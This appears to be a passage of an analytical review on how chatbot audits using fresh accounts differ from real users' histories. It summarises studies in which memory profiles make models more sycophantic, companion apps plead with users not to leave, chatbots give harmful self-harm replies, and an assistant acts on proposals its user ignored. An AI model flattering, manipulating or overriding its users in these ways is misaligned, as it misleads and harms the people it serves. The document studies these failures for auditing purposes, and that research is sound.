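OpenAI has questioned whether tests of this kind represent its product. The Center for Countering Digital Hate judged 63 of 120 replies from GPT-5 harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. Landymore reported on the news site Futurism that OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the programming interface instead of ChatGPT itself, and that the results did not reflect recent updates. OpenAI was less combative about *Fake Friend*. It said its work on refining ChatGPT was ongoing, according to an Associated Press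 report carried by PBS.

The point about the programming interface is fair, but it does not show that the app is safer. The Center found more harmful answers in the app for GPT-4o. When Kirgis and colleagues tested delusional and conspiratorial conversations, the app did better than the programming interface with GPT-4o but worse with GPT-5. The GPT-5 result may not apply to questions about self-harm, but it gives OpenAI no reason to assume that testing the app would have produced a lower figure.

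A broader objection is that the personas and prompts are contrived, because few people write to a chatbot as the testers did. Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, anticipated this in his introduction to *Fake Friend*, arguing that dismissing the results as "rare misuse" would overlook that they were reproducible, statistically significant and easy to elicit.

This answers only part of the objection. Sending a prompt 20 times can show that it reliably produces harmful replies, but not how many children ever send it. Ahmed gave a better defense when he told the Associated Press that the group wanted to test the guardrails. A safeguard against dangerous requests has to work however rarely people make them, and the only way to test that is to make such requests.

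To make its tests more realistic, ParentsTogether Action based its personas on profiles of real children and on documented conversations between children and Character.AI, and consulted parents and safety experts. The objection applies least to the farewell audit, because saying goodbye is ordinary and the apps produced manipulative replies without any attempt to provoke them.

The companies' objection implies that audits overstate harm, while the objection about missing memory and history implies that they may understate it. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) warns that brief tests may miss how harm develops through sustained dialogue. When the Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters on mental health, the characters' safeguards weakened over longer interactions, and two eventually supported a user's wish to come off prescribed medication. This is evidence about the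 length of an interaction, not about saved memories or the age of an account.

Both objections can be right about the same audit because they concern different quantities. Suppose new accounts receive a harmful reply to 50% of risky requests, and one conversation in a thousand contains such a request. Harmful replies then occur in only one conversation in 2,000, so treating 50% as the rate in ordinary use greatly overestimates the problem. But if a long history raises the rate of harmful replies to risky requests to 80%, the audit's 50% is too low for long-term users who make such requests. If a long history makes the chatbot more cautious, the 50% is too high for them.

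### What a first-day test captures well

New accounts work well for studying what an app does before it knows much about its user. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used them to examine five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. One researcher followed a script on newly reset phones, creating an account and a character, trying the free features, and then buying and canceling a subscription. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, and sent another message. For the later stages, two people independently marked up the recordings of each app, looking for designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

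New test accounts are most clearly suited to auditing sign-up, since no user has any history at that stage. Replika gave new users a long survey about their desires and mental health, and HiWaifu and Linky showed sexualized content on the first screen. The only difficulty is that people who joined years ago may have gone through an earlier version of sign-up.

A new account also gives a good view of a character's personality before the user changes it. Rauh and colleagues made only the minimum choices needed to set up each character. Expressions of vulnerability and longing were common from the start of the conversation on all five apps, and characters often claimed a connection with the user soon after the first exchange. Months of customization and saved memories could alter this personality, but they do not affect a new user's first impression.

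Tactics for bringing people back also begin on the first day. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications, and Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Features like these probably follow fixed rules, and so does the full-screen advertisement that HiWaifu plays whenever a user opens a chat. An auditor who finds such a rule on day 2 has fairly good reason to expect it on day 200, although the company may vary the rewards.

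There is less reason to expect the same of model-generated replies, because they can draw on the user's history. When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply was a plea to stay, while Linky's and Replika's were requests for an explanation. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of a character with a blank expression. These were single replies, and Rauh and colleagues do not present them as a systematic test of the models. They also say their short sessions could not explore memory or the features that unlock at higher relationship levels.

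The researchers also looked for signs of the same patterns in 13,984 Google Play reviews written between April 2025 and April 2026, and found differences between the apps similar to those in their own tests. This is some evidence that their findings extend beyond one tester's first days, but it is weak evidence about long-term users, because they searched the reviews for patterns they had already identified, and a review may not show how long its writer has used the app.

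## Experiments that give a model a user's history

Researchers can measure how a user's history changes a model's answers by sending the model the same question twice, once alone and once with material from the user's past conversations. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from the added material. These experiments use the model's programming interface, so they cover only the parts of a history that reach the model as text.

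### Two weeks of students' conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used histories from real people. For about two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges took their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot instead of ChatGPT or a similar product. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Students sent an average of 90 queries, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens (words or parts of words), ranging from about 4,400 to about 116,000.

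The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, readers had decided against the person asking. One person had gone to a hotel while a friend without a visa spent 17 hours stuck in an airport, and another had refused to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

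Each model answered under four conditions: no context, unrelated synthetic chats, a student's own chats, and a memory profile of up to 20 sentences based on those chats. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (n.s.) | +2.1 (n.s.) | +32.7 |
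| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |

For Claude, Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, a profile of 20 sentences or fewer had a much larger effect than the tens of thousands of tokens it came from. Llama showed the opposite pattern, but its results are less reliable because it answered some long contexts with gibberish. Excluding these cases left usable results for only 17 students' unrelated chats and 23 students' own chats.

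The changes are more informative than the rates in the first column, because the researchers shortened the Reddit posts and removed details, and some of the resulting cases are debatable. In one, a person had asked a friend to wear a hairnet after repeatedly finding hair in the food. A model that answers "you weren't wrong" may be right, but that does not explain why it would give this answer more often after reading about the user's personality.

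### Which students the figures describe

The figures in the last two columns do not describe the average student. Jain and colleagues estimated them with a regression that also had terms for gender and political views. For Gemini with a memory profile, the estimated change in percentage points is

change = 45.0 − 7.6 · man − 2.9 · liberal + 13.2 · man · liberal,

where "man" and "liberal" are 1 if the word describes the student and 0 if it does not. The 45 points are therefore the estimate for students who were neither men nor liberal, a group of only 8. Adding the other terms gives the estimates for everyone else, and weighting each group by its size gives the average.

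| Group | Students | Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory profile | GPT 5.1, memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither men nor liberal (reference group) | 8 | +45.0 | +2.8 |
| Men, not liberal | 13 | +37.4 | +5.4 |
| Liberal, not men | 11 | +42.1 | +8.6 |
| Liberal men | 6 | +47.7 | +6.2 |
| All students | 38 | +42.0 | +5.9 |

This hardly matters for Gemini, whose rate still rises by an average of 42 points, from 30% to about 72%. It matters more for GPT 5.1, for which Jain and colleagues report no significant change. Their test applied only to the reference group, and the average increase over all students is about twice as large. When they analyzed all the types of context together, they found a statistically significant increase of 5.8 points for the reference group. A memory profile probably did make GPT 5.1 slightly more agreeable.

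None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so they are not evidence that gender or politics affects flattery. For Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the regression also included how well the model understood the student's personality, and the estimate for the reference group is for a model with no understanding of it. Each step on the five-point scale for understanding changed the memory-profile estimates by less than one point, so this term makes little difference.

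### What length does without personal information

Jain and colleagues used the unrelated chats to separate the effect of a long context from the effect of knowing the user. They took the chats from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks, and joined enough of them to match the length of each student's history. Although these chats contained nothing about the student, they raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The students' own chats raised Gemini's rate by about 12 points, so most of that increase may have had nothing to do with who the student was.

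In GPT 5.1, the unrelated chats reduced sycophancy by about 9 points compared with no context, while the students' own chats seem to have had little effect. The model was about 11 points more sycophantic on average with the students' own chats than with unrelated chats of the same length. Whether a study finds that history increases sycophancy can therefore depend on what the researcher compares the history with.

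Jain suggested that length may sometimes matter more than content, according to Zewe's article for MIT's news office, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. A later experiment at Meta points more toward content. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each from a particular invented person and written to get the model to agree. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, and varied what the model read before the message.

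| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person the message was written for | +7.0 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding questions | −1.5 |
| 32,000 tokens including an invented person's chats, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Matching profile, then the technical questions | +2.4 |
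| Matching profile, then the same person's chats | +3.5 |

Here a long context without personal content slightly reduced agreement. The two experiments may differ partly because of their filler text, as well as their different models and questions. UltraChat conversations show a helpful chatbot doing what it is asked, while the technical questions at Meta may have set a more exacting tone. Prasad (2026), summarized in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), tested this more directly in 80,433 trials on six models. Whether the chatbot had tended to agree with the user or correct them earlier in the conversation mattered much more than the conversation's length, which had a reliable effect only in smaller models.

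An auditor therefore cannot imitate a long-term user by filling a conversation with arbitrary text, because the choice of text can shift the result in either direction. The Meta results also show that the effects of a profile and a conversation do not add up. A matching profile raised agreement by 7 points when it came directly before the message, but the profile and the same person's chats together raised it by only 3.5 points when the chats came between the profile and the message. Dana's saved note about loneliness might likewise affect the first reply of an evening more than the reply after thirty messages about her shift.

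### Mirroring political views

A chatbot needs some idea of a person's opinions to mirror them, though it can flatter someone it knows nothing about. Jain and colleagues tested mirroring separately by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. The students saw one answer written with their history and one written without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their views.

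On average, adding the history made no significant difference, but it did when the model could work out what the student believed. The researchers had each model guess the student's politics and asked the student to rate the guess's accuracy on a five-point scale. For each additional point of accuracy, answers written with the history moved closer to the student's views by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. If a model guessed a student's politics very accurately, its answers would therefore move about 0.4 points (Claude) or 0.25 points (GPT 4.1 Mini) closer to the student's views than if it could not guess them.

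These increases are modest, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the effect of adding a history. The researchers controlled which answers used the history but not which students had revealed their politics, and those students may differ in other ways. Still, 71% of students called GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate after only two weeks, although few of their chat topics were political. An auditor using a new account that contains nothing about its owner's politics would not see this mirroring, however many times they repeated the question.

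### The profile and the instruction to use it

In the student experiment, the prompt that included a memory profile also told the model to use the student's personality traits in forming its answer. The other conditions had no such instruction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have influenced the results more than the information about the student did. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to give the instruction with an empty profile or the profile without the instruction.

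*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mistaken belief that a user expressed in an earlier conversation leads a model to a wrong answer. It used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas that had established answers. For each one, a model wrote a plausible mistaken belief that would lead to a particular wrong answer, and two models acted out a conversation in which a user expressed that belief. The model under test then received the question alone, with the full conversation, or with notes on the conversation from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). For questions that a model answered correctly with no history, the researchers counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or notes.

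GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral dilemmas when it received the full conversation and on 41.2% when it received Mem0's notes. On the science and medical questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 3.5% with the notes. The notes contained much less text than the conversation, so the increase must come from what the memory system selected or how the prompt presented it. The researchers varied the selection and the presentation separately in further runs on the moral dilemmas.

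| What the model received | Minimal wording | Wording used to introduce memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Notes from the memory system | 27.7% | 31.2% |

With minimal wording, replacing the conversation with notes added 15 points. Changing only the wording added 9 points when the model received the conversation and 3.5 when it received the notes, so the instruction to personalize probably accounts for part of the 42-point average for Gemini, but is unlikely to account for all of it. In the Meta experiment, a profile of the wrong person had little effect, which suggests that the presence of a profile is not enough to produce a large effect.

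Commercial products also instruct their models how to use memories, so the student experiment was not necessarily wrong to include such an instruction. But each product has its own instructions and its own way of choosing memories. Jain and colleagues' profiles focused on personality, while most of the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues examined were about other things. As the previous sections described, ChatGPT may also leave a note out of an answer. The 42 points may be a fair estimate for a system that always supplies a personality profile and asks the model to use it, but nobody has shown that any major product works that way.

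The students' chats also differ from ordinary use. Every student talked to GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models received histories containing its replies instead of their own. The students knew that researchers would collect what they wrote. The researchers' software labeled conversations from only 6 of the 38 students as being about emotional well-being and personal growth. The experiment therefore shows little about people who use a chatbot for company.

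The automated judge, GPT-4o, is a smaller concern. Its labels matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of 300 sampled answers, and the raters agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. Errors that affect all conditions equally make differences between them look smaller. For example, if the judge mislabeled 18.5% of answers of each kind, a true difference of 60 points would appear as about 38. But the sample contained only answers written with no context or with the student's own chats. If answers based on a memory profile express criticism more gently, GPT-4o may have missed more of it, and the human check would not have revealed this.

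### When a memory system records the wrong thing

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to what memory systems leave out. A conversation may contain both a user's mistaken belief and the chatbot's objection to it, but a system that records only information about the user saves just the belief. The model then receives that belief without the objection the next time the subject comes up.

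They tested this by changing how the simulated chatbot responded to the mistaken belief. With Mem0, the rate of switching on moral dilemmas was 43.7% after the chatbot supported the belief and 42.1% after it criticized the belief, so the criticism was almost entirely lost. With Zep, which keeps some of what the chatbot said, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. The user's reaction had a much larger effect. If the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

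These results suggest that a chatbot pushing back may do little to protect the user later, unless the user concedes the point. They also suggest that companies could fix much of the problem. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. OpenAI's move from separate notes toward a continually updated summary might have a similar effect on ChatGPT, depending on what the summary keeps.

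A chatbot's memory can also include proposals the user never accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied AI assistants that can act for a user, for example by answering email. In one of its 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches and the user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives, and the assistant should ask before declining it. When the researchers added the assistant's past proposals to the information available from Mem0, a memory system, an assistant based on a Qwen model carried out 53% of the proposals its user had ignored, up from 26%.

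Ordinary chatbots have fewer opportunities to act on such errors, but they can still repeat them. Some items in *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, check whether a model will confirm a "memory" that is not in its records. Dash and colleagues found that real ChatGPT notes also include some unsupported guesses. If a mistaken note makes the chatbot more flattering, the user may have done nothing to cause the change, and an auditor who wrote only accurate notes for a test account would miss it.

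### Tests that search for failures

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found some of the highest failure rates. Each test item combines invented memories about a user with a question. In 200 sycophancy items, the memories include a belief or trait that should not change the answer, and the model fails if it defers to the user anyway. Another 200 items test for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of someone's life distorts an answer about another. For example, if Dana asked for help with a work email, the chatbot might bring up her divorce. The median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy items and 53% of the cross-domain items.

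The researchers found these items by searching for ones that made models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. The search then produced variations on the items that caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the most effective items on more models and kept those that still caused failures. They then added irrelevant memories for realism, and human reviewers discarded items that seemed unnatural. Of 660 sycophancy items from the search, 200 remained.

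The scoring raises the rates further, because a model fails an item if any of its three answers fails. With one answer per item, the median failure rate is about 87% for sycophancy and 28% for cross-domain leakage. GPT-5.2, the best model on both, failed 36% of the sycophancy items with one answer and 59% with three.

PersistBench chooses combinations of history and question that are likely to make a model fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it cannot estimate how often they appear in ordinary use. The long-term rate R in the earlier formula weights each history by how common it is among users. If one message in a hundred from long-term users resembled a PersistBench item, and a model failed on 97% of those messages and 1% of all others, its overall failure rate would be about 2%.

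Pulipaka and colleagues argue that their sycophancy items reflect realistic interactions and approximate the risk in deployed products. The human reviewers provide some assurance that the situations in these items are plausible, but not that they are common. The researchers also found that results depend heavily on which memories the model receives. When they supplied only the memories most similar in wording to the question, using their strictest threshold, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But models then failed 97% of the items that required a useful memory, up from 20%, so companies would be unlikely to use that setting. A product that selects memories more carefully could still have a much lower sycophancy failure rate than the benchmark's 97%.

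The comparisons within PersistBench are better evidence than the headline rates. When five models answered the same sycophancy questions without their memories, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. In a smaller sample, swapping memories between items reduced failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. So the content of the memories caused most of the failures. The judge was given the memories even when the model was not, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as sycophancy, which would make the true effect of memory larger than measured.

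*Recalling Too Well* has a similar limitation. It did not search for the worst cases, but it gave every simulated user a mistaken belief about the question that came later. A preliminary experiment in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also has this limitation, because it added one misleading memory to factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Real users sometimes have a false belief about what they are asking, but none of these tests measures how often.

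### Results on newer models

In the Meta experiment, a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o Mini. On this evidence, an auditor testing Opus 4.6 might miss very little by using an account without memories. However, newer models are not consistently more resistant to this effect.

But Bensal and colleagues found a large effect in a closely related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which switched to the user's answer on 1.6% of moral dilemmas when given the full conversation and on 40.2% when given Mem0's notes. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in PersistBench but still switched on 41.2% of the moral dilemmas with those notes. Whether a model appears robust depends heavily on what the memories contain and what the researchers ask.

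Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real products. Their messages were written to tempt a particular person's chatbot into agreement, so the matching profile was unusually relevant to the question. Most of a user's saved notes are irrelevant to most of their questions, so the effect of a profile on a typical message could be closer to the negligible effect of the mismatched one.

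A user's mood may also matter. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that telling a model about the user's recent emotional state can change how sycophantic it is, even when the cue is minimal. The experiment supplied the emotion in a description or a single message, not through an accumulated history. But saved notes, such as the one about loneliness in Dash and colleagues' data, can give a model much the same information.

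### Histories that make answers safer

Personal information can also improve a chatbot's advice. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), researchers added details about users' circumstances to questions about health and money, then rated how safe the answers were for those users on a seven-point scale. The added details raised the rating for the most vulnerable users from about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") to almost 4 ("moderately safe"), but changed it little for less vulnerable users.

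The users in that experiment disclosed their circumstances in the question itself. Saved memory could give the model the same kind of details when a user does not think to mention them. If a user has told a chatbot about an eating disorder, a saved note could lead the model to answer a later question about fasting more cautiously. An audit on new accounts would then overstate the product's danger to that user, provided the product stored the information and retrieved it when the user asked about fasting.

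Accurate memories can also correct a model. Bensal and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the simulated user held the right belief. When a model had first answered wrongly, it switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas and roughly 40% of the science and medical questions, whether it received the conversation or the notes. Because of this tendency to adopt a user's beliefs, a year of saved notes might make answers more accurate for a nurse asking about medication but less accurate for someone who has spent that year defending a false theory.

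## Tests on real users' own accounts

In the experiments above, researchers decided what history a model received and how to present it. A field evaluation uses real people's accounts, so the history is genuine and the product selects what to use from it. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran such a test, which produced the Tesla example, and found large differences between real accounts and the bare model. It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the users' histories.

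### Thirteen prompts in 800 accounts

The participants were 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers paid them $12 an hour and told them to open a new chat for each prompt. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, haircuts and credit cards. Two others came from a test of knowledge and two from a test of moral judgment. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface.

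Real accounts produced more varied recommendations than the bare model on all nine subjects. On the prompt about companies, the bare model recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. An auditor who used only the programming interface would have concluded that nearly everyone is recommended both companies.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used the same field method in *Personalization Double Binds*. Their prompts, questionnaire and sample sizes match those of the first paper, so the two papers probably analyze the same survey and should not count as independent evidence. ChatGPT's answers varied much more on some subjects than on others. When participants asked what cuisine to cook, it suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 who got a usable answer.

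The four test questions are weaker evidence than the recommendations. On one of the knowledge questions, real accounts gave all four answer choices, including some that the bare model never gave. But the researchers chose the questions because the bare model's answers to them varied, so the result does not show how often a personal account changes the answer to an ordinary exam question.

### How simulated users compared with real ones

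Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tested three cheap ways of imitating a real account through the programming interface. Two used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Simulated user | What the model received before the prompt | Variety of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Random history | A stranger's conversation, chosen at random | Less than real accounts |
| Relevant history | A stranger's conversation on a subject close to the prompt | Less than real accounts |
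| Written profile | An invented description, such as a mayor interested in public health, plus five sentences about a person | Often more than real accounts |

The researchers consider written profiles promising because they produced at least as much variety as real accounts, but they add that the answers themselves would also have to match. This condition matters a great deal for audits of manipulation. One of their measures of variety was Shannon entropy,

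H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recommendations that went to option i. The formula uses only the sizes of the shares and ignores which option each share belongs to. If a chatbot discourages 30% of real users from logging off and 70% of simulated users, H is about 0.61 in both groups. The simulation would match the variety perfectly and still be wrong about the behavior by 40 percentage points.

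A simulation could match the overall share of each answer and still give those answers to the wrong people. Real products do this too. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. Varied answers across real accounts therefore don't prove that a product has matched them to users correctly.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also compared scores on their 514 exam questions across ten simulated users. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was similar to the 3.7 points that then separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Their conclusion that personalization could completely reorder such rankings seems too strong, because a ranking could average over many users, and a user's history might move competing models' scores in the same direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results are more worrying,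 because it scored lower with some types of simulated user than in any of its runs without one, and averaging over more users would not remove a consistent drop.

The researchers present the spread among simulated users as a rough lower bound on the effect of real personalization on scores. But because of the cost, they did not put the 514 questions to real users. The true spread could be smaller, since the profiles they wrote often produced more variety than real accounts did.

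### Race and gender in real accounts

*Personalization Double Binds* found a much larger error in other simulations. The researchers tested 22 preregistered hypotheses by comparing the recommendations given to men and women, and to Black and White users. For each comparison, they checked whether the distance between the two groups' recommendations was larger than the distances produced by randomly regrouping the participants 10,000 times. Most differences were not statistically significant, but both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighborhoods to them.

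The researchers then repeated two methods from earlier studies that tell the bare model who is asking. One states a name associated with a particular race or gender. The other, from *Stereotype or Personalization?* by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, adds a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". With the added sentence, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of simulated Black users and 6% of simulated White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 participants, half of whom were Black. The added sentence also made the model recommend *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated man. The real accounts did not show this pattern.

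The contrast in the film recommendations is too large to blame on a small sample, although a nonsignificant result does not prove that two groups received the same treatment. The wording may partly explain the contrast. "Keep in mind" instructs the model to use the information, whereas a product may never have recorded a user's race, or may not retrieve it when the user asks for a film. The memory profiles in the student experiment by Jain and colleagues came with a similar instruction.

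The pasted conversations produced too little variety, while the written profiles and stated identities often produced too much, so no single correction would turn a simulated result into an estimate for real accounts.

A small effect of race and gender on film recommendations does not imply that a user's loneliness has a small effect on how a chatbot replies to a goodbye. The chatbot might ignore demographic details entirely and still use a saved note that the user has nobody else to talk to.

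### What else differed besides history

Real accounts differed from the bare model in more than their history. The ChatGPT and Gemini apps add hidden instructions, may use different randomness settings, and may have access to the user's location. To isolate the effect of history, the researchers would have needed to test new accounts in the same apps, and neither paper reports such a test.

The missing comparison is easy to write down. For some behavior, let B be its rate in the bare model, p(∅) its rate in fresh accounts in the app, and F its rate in the participants' accounts. Then

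F − B = [F − p(∅)] + [p(∅) − B].

The first bracket is the difference between participants' accounts and fresh ones. The second is the difference between the app and the bare model when neither has any history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured only the total, which for Tesla is 35 − 93 = −58 points. If fresh ChatGPT accounts would have named Tesla 90% of the time, the participants' accounts explain 55 of the 58 points. If fresh accounts would have named it 40% of the time, the participants' accounts explain only 5 points, and an auditor using a fresh account would have gotten nearly the same result as the participants.

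Location explains some of the differences. The researchers excluded answers that named only chain restaurants. Participants reported that 90 of the remaining 153 ChatGPT answers and 269 of the remaining 331 Gemini answers named local restaurants. An app can estimate location from an internet connection, so a new account on the same person's phone might well have named local restaurants too.

The dating-app results suggest that the chatbot apps' hidden instructions or filters also matter. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier draft of *Personalization Double Binds*, reports that the bare Gemini model recommended apps aimed at queer people 39% of the time without any information about the user. In the Gemini app, only 8 of 72 queer participants (11%) received such a recommendation. Additional information about queer users is unlikely to have made these recommendations less common, so something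 else in the product probably reduced the rate. The later version of the paper omits the 39% figure, so that figure deserves less weight. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, as the bare model recommended no such apps but 14 of 77 queer participants received a recommendation for one.

Of the survey's 400 ChatGPT participants, 238 had saved memories and 162 had none, so the researchers could have compared the two groups' answers. Neither paper reports this comparison. A large difference would have suggested that users' history affects the answers, though it would not have proved it, because people with saved memories probably also use ChatGPT more and for different things.

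Each participant asked each question only once, so random variation is a further problem. If the chatbot names Tesla for Dana but not for her neighbor, the reason may be something in their accounts or chance. *Personalization Double Binds* counts a recommendation as personalized whenever it falls outside the five most common answers, so its overall personalization figures include an unknown number of differences due to chance. The comparisons by race and gender avoid this problem because random regrouping shows how far apart two groups would be by chance alone.

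### The control that an audit of Google used

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) had dealt with most of these problems more than a decade earlier. The researchers paid 200 people $2 each to run Google searches while logged in to their own accounts. Participants changed a browser setting to send their traffic through the researchers' server, then opened a page that ran 80 searches automatically.

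Each time a participant's search arrived, the server ran the same search from two fresh Google accounts. Sending all three at once prevented changes in the news or in Google's index from looking like personalization. The researchers also sent them to the same Google address, because different data centers sometimes gave different results. They could then calculate

personalization = P(user ≠ fresh) − P(fresh ≠ fresh),

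where each P is the probability that two accounts get different results at the same position on the page. The second term measures how often results differ for reasons unrelated to the user. Suppose that two fresh accounts disagree on 10% of results, and that a user's account disagrees with a fresh one on 15%. Personalization then accounts for 5 points, and a study without the second fresh account would have reported 15.

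Participants' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because participants' searches had to use an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalization. A 2017 extended version of the study added 100 Bing users and found a figure of 15.8%.

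Individual searches differed widely around this average. Results varied most for companies and political topics, such as "home depot" and "human rights", and least for factual questions such as "what is gout". Participants often got store locations near them even though all the searches reached Google from the researchers' server. Google must have learned their locations some other way, probably from their accounts, and the fresh accounts could not reproduce that.

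The researchers also looked for the cause by building histories on accounts they controlled. For a week, these accounts searched, clicked on results or browsed websites typical of people of a particular age, income or ethnicity. None of these histories changed Google's results by more than the ordinary variation between identical accounts. Only being logged in and the location of the internet connection had a measurable effect.

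Real accounts produced different results, but tests using only the constructed histories could have led a researcher to conclude that a personal account made little difference. Hannak and colleagues cautioned that their method could detect personalization but could not establish its absence, and suggested that longer experiments might find an effect of history. The two findings may also be compatible, since the real accounts could have differed mainly in the location information Google had about their users, which a week of invented searches would not supply.

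The same design would suit a chatbot audit. Each time a participant told a companion app "I think I'll log off now", two fresh accounts could send the same message to the same app and model. Chatbots rarely word a reply the same way twice, so the auditor would compare how often the replies were manipulative instead of checking whether they were identical. The difference in that rate between participants' accounts and fresh accounts would estimate F − p(∅) directly, provided the fresh accounts used locations and age settings similar to the participants'.

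### Whose accounts the studies tested

The participants in the chatbot field study were not necessarily long-term users. The survey excluded people who had never used the chatbot but set no minimum period of use or number of conversations. The study's average therefore mixes people with extensive histories and people whose accounts were nearly as empty as an auditor's. By contrast, Dash and colleagues recruited people who reported using ChatGPT regularly.

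Before testing, the survey also required participants to switch memory on and invited those who had never filled in ChatGPT's custom instructions to do so if they would want them in daily use. These steps may have produced more personalization than some participants normally experienced. The field study also weighted all participants equally, whereas the formula for R in the first section weights people by how often they send a given kind of message.

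The researchers asked participants for links to three of their chats and examined 50 of these, of which 32 were usable. Four of the 32 contained earlier conversation, although participants were supposed to start afresh each time. The researchers argue that this does not affect their main conclusions, which seems reasonable for a contrast as large as 93% against 35%. Such lapses would matter more in a study of a small effect, such as whether saved memory makes a chatbot slightly more flattering.

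The products have also changed since the study. Participants took part in April and May 2025, when ChatGPT's list of saved memories was still a main source of personalization and Gemini relied on search history instead of past chats. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models. By late 2026 both products could draw on much more of a user's past, so history may have a larger effect today, but newer models may use it differently.

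Above all, neither paper measured manipulation. None of the 13 prompts gave the chatbot an obvious reason to flatter the user, plead with them or prolong the conversation. The field study is good evidence that answers from the bare model can be unrepresentative, but it does not estimate how often long-term users encounter these behaviors.

### Cost, fatigue and privacy

Tests on real accounts are hard to run because people have to do the work. In the study of Google, a web page ran all 80 searches for each participant, but in the chatbot study, participants had to copy every prompt and answer by hand, which was a lot to ask even for 13 prompts. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, only 800 finished it. Those who gave up said they did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account, or that the chatbot was too slow.

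That limit makes it hard to measure anything that happens only some of the time. Testing ten goodbyes with each participant would use most of the 13 prompts on one question, and the earlier exchanges could affect the later replies. A field evaluation can still estimate an average by testing many people once each, but the auditor would learn little about any one person's risk.

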